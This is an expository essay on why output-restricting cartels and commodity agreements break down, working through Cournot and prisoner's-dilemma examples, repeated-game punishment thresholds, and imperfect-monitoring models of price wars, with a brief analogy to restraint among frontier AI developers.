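# Why output-restricting cartels and commodity agreements break down

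## How restricting output pays the group and tempts each member

A cartel is a group of independent producers who agree to restrict output or fix prices in order to raise their joint profit. When a good becomes scarcer, buyers pay more for each unit, and up to a point the higher price outweighs the lost sales. Railways, sugar refiners, shipping lines, makers of citric acid and oil-exporting states have all formed cartels. Some of their agreements lasted decades, and others fell apart within months.

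Most such agreements set quotas, which cap how much each member may produce or export. A member cheats if it produces above its quota or sells below the agreed price without leaving the agreement. Outsiders are producers the agreement does not bind, whether they were already in the market or entered because the price rose. Extra supply from outsiders also pushes the price down, but it is a separate problem from cheating because it breaks no promise.

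### Cartels, producer states and treaties

Private cartels now mostly operate in secret, because the law forbids them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, defines them in its *Recommendation concerning Effective Action against Hard Core Cartels* (2019) as agreements between competitors to raise prices, restrict supply or divide up markets. All 37 countries that answered an OECD (2025) survey on how they had carried out the recommendation, and the European Union, had a matching definition and ran leniency programmes, which offer lighter penalties to a firm that reports its own cartel. Before the Second World War, many cartels outside the United States were legal, and firms signed written agreements. The members generally assumed that no court would enforce these agreements, according to Levenstein and Suslow's survey of the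 evidence on private cartels, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006).

Governments that own or control a resource can restrict output openly. The best-known case is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded in 1960. Levenstein and Suslow deliberately leave OPEC out of their survey. Its members want stability at home and influence abroad as well as profit, and states can enforce a bargain in ways that firms cannot. A model of pure profit-seeking therefore fits OPEC less well than a cartel of chemical companies.

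A commodity agreement is a treaty between governments, often of both producing and consuming countries, to hold a commodity's price within a range. Governments set up nearly 30 of them for goods other than oil during the twentieth century, according to the World Bank's *New shocks, old tools*. Those made before the Second World War typically had only producers as members, and later ones included buyers too. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 had 42 producing members and seven major consuming ones. According to the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025), the buyers agreed to support prices for largely political reasons: the United States wanted stable governments in Central America, and European countries wanted to help former colonies.

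Besides quotas, these treaties often used a buffer stock, a stockpile whose manager buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. The manager needs a lot of money to defend the bottom of the price range and a lot of the commodity to defend the top, and either can run out. The U.S. International Trade Commission noted in the 1970s that buffer stocks had historically failed to hold price ceilings but had done somewhat better at holding floors.

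### Two producers in one market

Suppose two producers, A and B, sell an identical good. Buyers will take a combined output of Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 10 to make. If A and B acted as a single owner, their joint profit would be Q × (100 − Q) − 10Q, or Q × (90 − Q). This is largest at Q = 45, where the price is 55 and the joint profit is 2,025. Splitting the output evenly gives each producer a quota of 22.5 units and a profit of 1,012.5.

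Without an agreement, each producer picks the output that is most profitable for itself, given what it expects the other to make. If B makes b units, A's profit from making a units is a × (90 − a − b), which is largest at a = (90 − b)/2. B reasons in the same way, so both are choosing their best reply only when each makes 30 units. The price is then 40 and each earns 900. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. They name this model of competing outputs after Cournot, who wrote in the early nineteenth century. Osborne's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* works through a market with a higher demand curve and a higher unit cost but the same gap of 90 between them, so the outputs and profits are the same as here and only the prices differ.

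Restraint therefore raises each producer's profit by 12.5 percent, from 900 to 1,012.5, and raises the price to buyers by 37.5 percent. Those percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example. For real cartels, Levenstein and Suslow's reference entry *cartels* cites a large review by Connor and Lande, who put the median overcharge at about 25 percent. The range is wide, and a coal cartel in north-east England, which ran on and off from 1770 to 1845, seems to have raised prices by only 6 to 8 percent. Many of the underlying studies are also weak evidence of overcharges, because they record that prices rose after the cartel formed without estimating what the price would have been otherwise.

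If A cheats while B holds to 22.5 units, A's best output is (90 − 22.5)/2, or 33.75 units. The price then falls from 55 to 43.75, A earns about 1,139, and B earns about 759.

| What A and B do | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their quotas | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| A cheats as profitably as it can | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 | 759 |
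| A makes 30, B keeps to its quota | 30 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 1,125 | 844 |
| No agreement | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |

If A makes 23.5 units instead of 22.5, the price drops by 1, to 54. A earns the margin on one more unit and takes the lower price only on its own sales, so its profit rises by 21.5. B takes the lower price on all 22.5 of its units and sells no more than before, so its profit falls by 22.5. Together they are worse off by 1, but A is tempted to make the extra unit because its own profit rises and the loss falls on B. If A raises its output all the way to 33.75 units, it gains about 127 and B loses exactly twice as much, about 253.

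The agreement therefore benefits its members, but each can earn more by breaking it while the others comply. In other words, the quotas that maximise joint profit are not a Nash equilibrium. Osborne shows that this holds in Cournot's model for any ordinary downward-sloping demand curve, so the result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the example.

### Why restraint fails when the game is played once

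This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses, but if both confess they serve longer than if both had kept quiet. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain to psychologists a game that Flood and Dresher had tried out on two colleagues in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

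The table shows a dilemma if each producer can make either 22.5 units or 30. If B makes 22.5, A earns 1,125 by making 30 and 1,012.5 by making 22.5. If B makes 30, A earns 900 by making 30 and 844 by making 22.5. Making 30 pays better in both cases. B faces the same figures, so both make 30 and earn 900 each, although each would earn 1,012.5 if both made 22.5.

Real producers can pick any output, and making 30 units beats making 22.5 only if the other producer makes less than 37.5. But producers who think through each other's replies would not make that much. Suppose A expects B to cheat by making 33.75 units. A's best reply is about 28.1, B's best reply to that is about 30.9, and A's reply to that is about 29.5. The replies converge on 30, so a producer who reasons this way would not stop at 22.5.

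Talking beforehand does not help in the one-shot game. A can promise to make 22.5 units and break the promise without penalty, and if B believes it and holds back, cheating is most profitable for A. A binding contract with a penalty of more than 127 for overproducing would solve the problem by wiping out the gain. Private cartels cannot get such a contract, because the courts of most countries now punish the agreement itself. Treaties between governments have a milder version of this problem, because there is usually no court that can penalize a state for exceeding its export quota.

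The one-shot game omits the fact that producers in a real market usually meet again. The threat of retaliation may then make cheating unprofitable.

### Five ways an agreement ends

The example has only two producers, identical to each other, in a market that never changes and with no police. Real agreements have none of these comforts. They break down in five main ways:

1. Members cheat. MacAvoy, who studied American railroad cartels of the nineteenth century, concluded that they failed because members could not stop one another from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow point out that this is contested, and that later researchers have mined one of the same cartels for lessons in how to succeed.
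2. Outsiders enter or expand. At a price of 55, anyone who can make the good for 10 has a strong reason to start. Seven exporting countries agreed in 1931 to restrict sugar, and by the World Bank's account the agreement collapsed in 1935 because countries outside it had raised their output.
3. Members fall out over shares. Half each is the obvious split between identical producers, but it stops being obvious once costs differ. In the American pasta industry of the 1930s, large low-cost firms and small high-cost ones wanted very different prices. They could not agree even while federal law allowed industry-wide codes, which many other industries were using to hold prices up.
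4. A shock hits that the agreement cannot absorb. If demand in the example fell to P = 80 − Q, the best joint output would drop from 45 units to 35, and the members would have to negotiate new quotas while their profits were falling. The natural rubber agreement met a stranger version of this. During the Asian financial crisis the currencies of the main producing countries fell, the price in local money went up, and the agreement's rules set off sales from its buffer stock although demand was weak. It ended in 1999.
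5. The law steps in. Prosecutors broke up a cartel of some forty American makers of electrical equipment that had run through the 1950s, and the case led to the first jail sentences under the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, treat "death by antitrust" separately from natural death. That seems right, because a cartel that prosecutors close might otherwise have gone on for years.

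In practice, these causes overlap. War cut German bromine producers off from export markets, and once the American firm Dow Chemical saw that they could no longer retaliate, it began selling in regions that their agreement had reserved for the Germans. That could be classed as either a shock or cheating. The wheat agreement of 1933 lasted less than a year because of both weak monitoring and a bumper harvest. Not every ending is a failure, however. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* lists the copper cartel of 1918 as a success, since it existed to sell off surpluses from the First World War and disbanded in 1924.

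### From commodities to AI developers

The question has recently come up about frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Some say they want AI capability to grow more slowly, but a company that slowed alone could lose ground to rivals that did not. Its choice looks much like the one between producing 22.5 units and 30.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether restraint can last in such a position. A model can establish which conditions would be enough for restraint to hold if the parties behave as it assumes. Laboratory markets can test whether people do behave that way, because an experimenter can change one condition at a time, though the stakes are small. The best sources on the daily running of a cartel are its own records and the rulings of the authorities that pursued it. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington 2006) draws on about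 20 such rulings by the European Commission, but all of them concern cartels that got caught. Statistics on hundreds of cartels can show how often each ending occurs, but they have the same bias. Levenstein and Suslow warn that nobody knows whether the cartels that prosecutors find resemble the ones that escape. OPEC and the commodity treaties worked in public, so researchers can compare quotas with actual output, but the governments involved wanted other things besides profit.

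## When the threat of retaliation can hold an agreement together

A member that overproduces earns extra profit for one round, but if the others respond by dropping their own quotas, it then earns only the profits of open competition. The standard model of this threat comes from Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Each member keeps to its quota as long as everyone has done so, and after any breach they all permanently return to the output they would choose without an agreement. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy.

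Members don't need a court to enforce the threat of retaliation. The punishment is a return to the output they would choose without an agreement. That output is a Nash equilibrium, so no member gains by being the only one to back out of the punishment.

### The critical discount factor

Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how much members care about later profit. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of profit received one period later, and it lies between 0 and 1. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, δ is 1/1.10, or about 0.91.

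Call a member's profit per round C if everyone complies, D in the round when it cheats, and N if there is no agreement. Assume that the others are certain to see the cheating before the next round. A member that always complies earns C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A member that cheats now earns D once and N ever after, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to:

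δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In the two-producer example, C is 1,012.5, D is about 1,139 and N is 900. The threshold is therefore 126.6/239.1, or about 0.53 (exactly 9/17 before rounding). Cheating brings in about 126.6 extra once and costs 112.5 in every later round.

This condition is easy to meet. A discount factor of 9/17 corresponds to an interest rate of 89 percent per round, and if a round is a month, hardly any solvent business is that impatient. So if real agreements between two similar producers fail, impatience is unlikely to be the only reason.

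Members whose δ is below the threshold can still sustain looser quotas. If δ is only 0.3, quotas of 22.5 units will not hold but quotas of about 25.9 will, and each producer earns about 990. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* (2012), a chapter of lecture notes on cartels, derives the general rule that more patient firms can sustain tighter quotas. In the simplest model of firms that compete by setting prices, a looser agreement is no easier to sustain, because a firm that undercuts by a penny takes the whole market. Two firms can sustain the full monopoly price if δ is at least 0.5, but no collusive price if it is lower. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, uses this price-setting model for most of its results.

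A punishment can also be harsher and shorter than the grim trigger. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe "carrot and stick" strategies, in which everyone floods the market for one round after a breach and then returns to the quotas. If both producers in the example make 37.5 units in the punishment round, the price drops to 25 and each earns 562.5, which is 450 less than under the agreement. The immediate gain of 127 from cheating outweighs that loss in the next round only if δ is below about 0.28. The innocent producer also gives up profit by joining the flood, and does so only because refusing would set off another round of punishment.

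All this shows only that restraint can last. In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of the folk theorem, which says that if the players are patient enough, almost any division of profits that leaves each better off than the worst the others could force on it can be an equilibrium. Competing hard in every round is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium producers will settle on.

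### Why more members make restraint harder

With n equal producers, the same steps give a threshold of (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1). This table uses the same market as the two-producer example.

| Producers | Agreed profit each | Profit in the round of cheating | Profit with no agreement | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,012.5 | 1,139 | 900 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 675 | 900 | 506 | 0.57 |
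| 5 | 405 | 729 | 225 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 202.5 | 613 | 67 | 0.75 |

A member with a tenth of the market has a small quota, so it bears little of the price fall that its own extra output causes. Cheating triples its profit for one round, whereas one of two producers would gain only an eighth. The one-off gain from cheating rises from 127 with two producers to 410 with ten, but the loss in each later round grows much less, from 112.5 with two producers to 180 with five, then falls to 136 with ten. With a hundred producers the threshold is 0.96. The threshold rises faster with the number of firms when they compete by setting prices, because it is then 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten firms.

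Large cartels are still possible with these numbers, since 0.75 corresponds to an interest rate of 33 percent per round. Large groups also have more reason to try, because in the table an agreement raises profit by an eighth for two producers but triples it for ten. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, argue that the repeated-game model fits firms that coordinate without talking better than it fits outright cartels. The prosecuted cartels in the sample they describe have six members on average, often of very unequal size. Talking presumably lets larger groups coordinate than could do so silently, though cartels with many members may also be easier to catch.

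### How delay weakens the threat

Now suppose that the others take k rounds to find out. The cheat earns D in each of those rounds before its profit falls to N, and the condition becomes:

δᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

If detecting cheating takes k rounds, the discount factor is therefore replaced by its k-th power. Two producers who need four rounds to detect cheating must each have a discount factor of about 0.85, the fourth root of 0.53, instead of 0.53.

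The threat of retaliation depends on how much calendar time passes before cheating is detected. If detection takes a year, two producers will keep to their quotas at any interest rate below 89 percent a year. With a delay of five years the limit is about 14 percent, and with ten years it is under 7 percent, which is within the range of what ordinary firms pay to borrow.

Slow retaliation weakens an agreement in the same way as slow detection. A producer locked into long contracts may see cheating at once and still be unable to respond. Large buyers can exploit this. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the American government, which bought vaccines in bulk so that suppliers competed less often and had more to gain each time by undercutting one another.

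When a producer cheats by building a large plant, the others cannot retaliate and can only adapt. Ivaldi and colleagues report that Kühn, in an analysis for a merger case in the paper industry, found no scope for collusion over capacity when demand is constant and plants never wear out. Growing demand or ageing plants restore some of the threat, because all producers will soon build again and a cheat can lose out in that round of construction. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion over research and development very unlikely, because the results are uncertain, the lags are long and rivals cannot easily see what each other is doing.

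### Booms and declines

The threshold in the formula depends on profit today relative to profit later. Suppose the number of buyers in the example rises by half for a single round. Cheating in that round brings in 190 instead of 127, but the punishment still costs 112.5 per round because it comes in ordinary rounds. The threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.63.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, built a theory on this effect. In their model, everyone can see how strong demand is before choosing a price or an output, and a boom now doesn't help predict demand next year. The members foresee the temptation and deliberately settle for less in good times, so no one cheats and no one is punished. If they set prices rather than output, the agreed price falls once demand passes a certain level. Most economists at the time associated price wars with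 recessions. In the 1984 working paper, Rotemberg and Saloner checked the cement industry, a standard example of cartels collapsing in slumps, and found to their surprise that cement prices moved strongly against the business cycle.

Real booms, however, usually last a while and then turn, so current demand helps predict future demand. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) models demand as a cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still largest at the peak, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, because a price war would then destroy less future profit. At the same level of demand, prices are therefore lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

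If the market shrinks by a fifth every round, later profits count for a fifth less each time, and the two producers need a discount factor of at least 0.66 to sustain the agreement. If it shrinks by half every round, no discount factor is high enough. Steady growth makes the agreement easier to sustain for the same reason, as long as it does not attract new producers.

The finding about recessions depends on firms being able to raise output freely to punish a cheater. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that the finding can reverse when capacities are small. Firms already running near full capacity can't raise output much during a boom, so a price war then does less harm to the firm that cheated.

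### Unequal members

A low-cost producer has less to fear from a price war because it can survive one. Suppose two price-setting firms have unit costs of 10 and 28 and sell to buyers who will pay up to 100. If they split the market evenly, the high-cost firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep to the agreement. The low-cost firm needs at least 0.625, because even in a price war it could keep selling at just under 28. A larger market share makes the low-cost firm less tempted to cheat, but it leaves the high-cost firm with a smaller share and more reason to cheat. The best split in Ivaldi and colleagues' model gives the low-cost firm about 56 percent of the market and lowers the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement to 0.56.

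Unequal capacity has a similar effect. A firm with large spare capacity can gain more sales by cheating, and smaller rivals are less able to retaliate. If one of two firms has twice the capacity of the other, the threshold in the same model is 0.67, even when they divide the market in proportion to capacity.

Members may also differ in patience, and the least patient may need the largest share of the market to stay in the agreement. Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.8 and a third is short of cash. With equal shares, the third firm would cheat if its discount factor were below 0.67. The two patient firms would still keep to the agreement with a fifth of the market each, which leaves three-fifths for the third. The third firm would then cheat only if its discount factor were below 0.4.

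### A known last round

Suppose the two producers know that they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round neither can threaten to retaliate later, so both make 30 units. Both can foresee this, so restraint in the ninth round would not change the tenth, and they make 30 units in the ninth as well. The same holds for every earlier round, so the agreement never starts. *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out this reasoning, called backward induction, together with the chainstore paradox that Selten published in 1978. In the paradox, a chain with shops in twenty towns wants to deter local rivals by fighting the early ones, but it has no reason to fight in the last town and so, by the same logic, no reason to fight in the first.

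The unravelling happens only if everyone knows for sure when the market will end. If the market instead has some chance of ending after each round, that chance lowers the effective discount factor and the ordinary condition applies. With a 20 percent chance of ending each time, the two producers need a discount factor of 0.66, the same as in a market that shrinks by a fifth. Ivaldi and colleagues treat drastic innovation the same way. If either of two price-setting firms might at any time make a discovery that drives the other out of the market, both have less future profit to protect. A 20 percent chance of such a discovery per round raises the discount factor they need from 0.5 to 0.625.

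### Would the members really punish?

The grim trigger hurts the producer that kept the agreement as much as the one that cheated. Suppose A has cheated and both producers are due to make 30 units forever, earning 900 each. A can propose that they return to their quotas, which would give them 1,012.5 each. B cannot recover what it has already lost, so it does better by accepting. But if A can expect B to accept, the threat should not have deterred it from cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989) made this objection precise in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They argued that, at a minimum, an agreement must never put its members on a path that all of them like less than another path the same agreement provides for. The grim trigger fails this test, and they called agreements that pass it weakly renegotiation-proof.

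Restraint can survive the objection if the punishment rewards the victim. Suppose that after A exceeds its quota, A produces nothing for one round while B produces the full 45 units, and then both return to their quotas. B earns 2,025 in that round, so it doesn't want to pardon A. A could refuse to sit out and earn about 506 by selling against B, but it would then face the same penalty again. It does better to submit if its discount factor is at least 0.5, which is slightly below the minimum for the grim trigger. This rule is a compensation scheme, in which a member that exceeded its share makes up the others' losses, here by producing less later.

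Farrell and Maskin found that any split of the monopoly profit between two patient producers in such a market passes their test if each gets more than a ninth. To pass a stricter test, which also requires that no other agreement passing the first would suit both sides better, each must get more than a quarter. An even split passes both. For the prisoner's dilemma, van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) showed that cooperation survives the objection at exactly the same discount factors as before.

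Price-setting firms have more trouble sustaining collusion, since a price low enough to hurt the cheater leaves little profit for the punisher. Farrell and Maskin could sustain it only by having the punisher pick its price at random, and even then each firm needed nearly a third of the monopoly profit. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) attributes the difficulty to the assumption that firms can undercut by infinitely small amounts. When prices move in steps, as they do in practice, the weak test rules out no outcome that matters.

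Theorists have not settled on the right test. *Renegotiation in the repeated Cournot model (2005)* adds a symmetry requirement, under which two equal producers cannot sustain the monopoly outcome at any discount factor. Farrell and Maskin recount that De Marzo instead assumed any member can always insist on the original terms. Under that assumption, patient members lose very little. Farrell and Maskin also doubted that their own tests suit groups of three or more, where some members could make a new deal without the rest.

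Members who can talk after a breach will probably not carry out a punishment that ruins them all. This objection weakens the case for the grim trigger more than the case that members can sustain restraint. A lasting agreement therefore needs a penalty that the victims gain from imposing and that the cheat would rather accept than leave the agreement.

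## Why secret cheating is hard to detect and how price wars can follow

So far we have assumed that members of an agreement always find out about cheating for certain, if sometimes late. In practice, cheats hide what they do, and the other members see only signs such as a lost customer or a weak market price, which bad luck can also cause. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. It changes both how hard restraint is to sustain and what a working cartel looks like from outside.

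### Reading cheating from lost customers

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats policing a cartel as a problem of information. A member that secretly gives a buyer a discount will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate if the others ask, and it may have hidden the discount in better service or terms. Buyers are also unreliable sources, because a buyer that reveals a discount may lose it, and some buyers invent offers to test the other sellers. But a discount helps the cheat only if it wins business, so the other members can look for cheating by watching where customers go.

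Secret discounts are easiest to detect when a seller gives them to many small buyers. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance of learning about each discount. If a seller gives n customers a discount, the rival learns of at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 customers and over 99.99 percent for 1,000. Stigler therefore expected sellers to charge small shops the agreed price while secretly undercutting it for large chains and industrial buyers.

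To detect cheating on sales to large buyers, the members have to rely on statistics. Suppose ten sellers share 100 equal buyers, and each buyer has a 90 percent chance of returning to its usual seller if nobody cheats. A seller then has ten regular customers and loses one per round on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95, so losing two is not unusual. If it had 100 regulars, it would lose ten on average, with a standard deviation of 3. That is 3 percent of its regulars instead of about 9.5 percent, so a cheat could hide a smaller percentage increase in sales. This percentage is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of buyers.

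When there are more sellers, a cheat has more rivals to take customers from. Stigler assumed that a seller suspects a rival when its own losses and that rival's gains are both at least one standard deviation above normal, which happens by chance about one time in ten. With 100 buyers and two sellers, a cheat can raise its sales by about 4 percent without arousing suspicion. With ten sellers, it can gain about 5 percent from each of its nine rivals, or nearly 50 percent in all. If the nine pool their information, the limit falls to about 29 percent, though one of them may be cheating too.

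A steady flow of new buyers also helps a firm cheat undetected, because nobody knows which firm they would otherwise have chosen. In construction almost every large job is a one-off, so rivals can't detect cheating by watching for lost repeat customers. Cheating is much easier to detect when governments open sealed bids in public, since every bidder immediately sees who bid low. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work best against such buyers.

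Cartel members can distinguish cheating from bad luck more reliably as evidence accumulates. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to someone playing with a die that may be loaded. Losing 20 of 50 rounds when chance would give 15 might be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 when chance would give 300 is not. However, waiting for more evidence delays retaliation, which weakens the threat.

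Stigler called his own evidence fairly favourable but not strong. Among American steel products in 1939, discounts from list prices were mostly larger where production was spread over more firms. For example, the discount was 8.8 percent for cold-rolled strip against 3.2 percent for structural shapes. (His text states the relation backwards, but his figures are clear.) One very large steel buyer refused to disclose what it paid, to protect its suppliers. Stigler also found that advertising rates on local radio fell only slightly as the number of stations rose, which fits his view that the number of rivals is only one of several influences.

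### Price wars that no cheating started

A price war is a period in which cartel members stop restricting output, either as a punishment or because the agreement has failed. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modeled a cartel in which price wars recur even though nobody cheats.

The producers in the model sell an identical good and choose only how much to make. Each knows its own output and sees the market price, but it cannot see the others' output. Demand varies at random from round to round, and nobody observes it directly either. A low price may therefore mean that somebody overproduced or that buyers wanted less. The members agree on a quota for each producer, a trigger price and a length of punishment, T, and then act as follows:

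1. Everyone keeps to its quota as long as the price stays at or above the trigger.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, everyone switches to the output it would choose without an agreement and stays there for T rounds, whatever the price does meanwhile.
3. Everyone then returns to the quotas until the next low price.

(Green and Porter count T from the low price itself, so in their notation the punishment lasts T − 1 rounds.)

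The two producers from the earlier example show why it is hard to choose a trigger price. With quotas of 22.5 units each, the usual price is 55. Suppose that luck multiplies the price by anything between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely, and that a price below 44 triggers a price war. If both producers comply, the price still falls below 44 in 30 percent of rounds and starts a price war even though nobody cheated. If A cheats by making 33.75 units, the price falls below 44 in 51 percent of rounds, so A escapes punishment about half the time.

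A producer that exceeds its quota earns more now but raises the chance of T low-profit rounds. In equilibrium, these two effects exactly balance for the last unit it makes, so no member wants to exceed its quota. Because all the members can work this out, they know that weak demand caused any price drop, but they start the price war anyway. If they didn't respond to low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and the quotas would collapse. Once the war has begun, no producer gains by restricting its output alone.

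This is a strange thing to expect of people who can talk to one another. They should be even more tempted to renegotiate here than after real cheating, since they all know that nobody cheated.

Members can reduce the cost of price wars by agreeing to slightly higher quotas than a single owner would choose. Raising each quota in the example from 22.5 to 23.5 units lowers each producer's profit by only 2, from 1,012.5 to 1,010.5, because joint profit is nearly flat around its peak. But it cuts the most a member can gain by cheating in a round from about 127 to 95, so rarer or shorter wars are enough to deter cheating.

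Green and Porter showed that a working cartel can produce a sudden fall in price followed some time later by a sudden recovery. Economists had usually read this pattern as the failure of a cartel and an attempt to revive it, and some concluded that the authorities could leave such an industry alone because competition was already undermining the cartel. In Green and Porter's example, members check prices weekly, a normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks. Prices are therefore low about a fifth of the time, with roughly one war a year, and the pattern can continue indefinitely. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railroads in the 1880s.

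Green and Porter admitted that few industries fit the model directly. It requires a stable industry whose members know one another's costs, cannot punish one firm separately and lack accurate, up-to-date figures on market shares.

### Two sellers who cannot tell bad luck from undercutting

In a 1988 textbook, Tirole put the same idea into a model simple enough to solve by hand. Two sellers of an identical good set prices, and all buyers go to the cheaper one. In each round, nobody buys with probability α. Otherwise, if both sellers charge the monopoly price, they split the monopoly profit Π equally. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it.

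The sellers cannot charge the monopoly price in every round, because each would have to keep its price up however often it sold nothing, and its rival could then undercut it without fear of punishment. *Dynamic Competition* (Ellison, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a seller that holds its price through a million rounds without a sale.

So they agree that whenever either of them sells nothing, both will charge cost, and earn nothing, for T rounds. Let V be the present value of a seller's profits while the agreement is in its normal phase, and W the value at the start of a punishment. Since a punishment is just T rounds of zero profit followed by a return to normal, W = δᵀV. In the normal phase:

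V = (1 − α)(Π/2 + δV) + αδW

A seller that undercuts by a penny takes the whole of Π if there is demand, and brings on the punishment either way. That is worth (1 − α)Π + δW. Undercutting does not pay if δ(V − W) ≥ Π/2, meaning that the value lost by going into a punishment must be at least the extra half of the market that a cheat would win. Substituting for V and W gives:

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1

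If α = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.954 with one round of punishment, which is too small, and 1.003 with two, which is just enough. A longer punishment would also deter cheating, but the sellers have to go through it every time demand fails, so the shortest sufficient one is best. With T = 2, they keep about 75 percent of what they would earn if they could charge the monopoly price in every round. Under a grim trigger, which would end restraint permanently after the first round without demand, they would keep only 36 percent.

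This table holds δ at 0.9 and varies the noise.

| Chance of no demand in a round | Shortest sufficient punishment | Share of monopoly profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 rounds | 85% |
| 0.2 | 2 rounds | 75% |
| 0.3 | 4 rounds | 52% |
| 0.4 | 8 rounds | 33% |
| 0.45 | none | no restraint possible |

Noise sets off more price wars. It also makes the normal phase less valuable, so the sellers have less to lose and each war has to be longer to deter cheating. Even an endless punishment deters cheating only if (1 − α)δ is at least one half. At α = 0.2, the sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.625, compared with 0.5 when there is no noise. If α is one half or more, no punishment is enough, however patient the sellers are.

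Tirole called the all-or-nothing demand contrived, and the exact cut-off of one half depends on that assumption. With ordinary demand, sales or prices can be somewhat low or very low, and members can choose how low a figure must be before they act on it.

### Harsher punishments for the clearest signs

Green and Porter assumed a particular form of punishment. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the best agreement among all those that treat members alike. They found that the best agreement needs only two levels of output, and that members need to check only which of two ranges the price is in.

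In the good phase, every member restricts its output, and a price below a threshold moves them all into the bad phase. There, each member has to produce more than it would choose for itself, so it is tempted to produce too little. A high price suggests that some members are doing so, and the bad phase continues. Once the price falls far enough to suggest that everyone is flooding the market as agreed, they return to restraint. These price wars therefore have no set length.

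Members use the harshest punishment they can get one another to carry out, and they reserve it for the prices that most strongly suggest cheating. The two-producer example shows why. Cheating raises the chance of a price war from 30 to 51 percent with a trigger of 44, and from 10 to 25 percent with a trigger of 33. The lower trigger catches fewer cheats, so each war must cost a third more to deter them equally well. But honest members set off wars only a third as often, and their expected loss from false alarms falls by more than half. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's 1992 explanation that a milder punishment for a wider range of prices is generally wasteful, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well.

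This reasoning depends on lower prices always being stronger evidence of high output. Tirole notes that if they are, and members can punish only by returning to the output they would choose without an agreement, the best punishment lasts forever. The two sellers in his example do better with short price wars because selling nothing is their only bad sign, so they have no clearer sign to save a harsher punishment for.

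### Making the over-seller pay

A price war hurts every member, so a cartel that knows who sold too much does less damage by making that member compensate the others. Stigler thought fixed market shares were probably the best protection against secret discounts, provided that members could inspect one another's output and redistribute gains and losses by a formula when sales departed from those shares. Legal cartels often did this, but it is dangerous for illegal ones because the payments and output records are evidence against them.

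*Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) returns to the setting in which members know one another's sales but not their prices. This setting matches several prosecuted cartels, including those in vitamins and in lysine, an additive for animal feed. In the markets the paper studies, punishments that fall equally on everyone cannot sustain any collusion. Collusion can survive if firms that sold more than their quotas compensate those that sold less, for instance by buying goods from them. The payment moves profit from one member to another, whereas a price war destroys it. Ellison's slides attribute the general version of this point to Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994). In many markets, shifting market share away from the likely cheat avoids the waste of a price war. Green and Porter's producers don't have this option, since a single market price cannot show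 which of them overproduced.

Better information does not always help a cartel, though. Several recent cartels deliberately kept each member's prices and sales private from the others. In 2018 Sugaya and Wolitzky suggested that this was because information about rivals also helps a firm cheat more profitably. If a cartel has divided up the market, a member that knows the others' prices and sales in their own markets can choose the best time and price to sell there. Their result covers cartels of this kind under particular conditions, so it is an exception to Stigler's argument rather than a refutation.

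### Telling these price wars from price wars in booms

Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of price wars in booms depends on producers seeing demand before they act. In Green and Porter's theory, producers cannot see demand, and price wars follow periods when it has been low. Data on prices, output and demand can therefore help distinguish the two theories.

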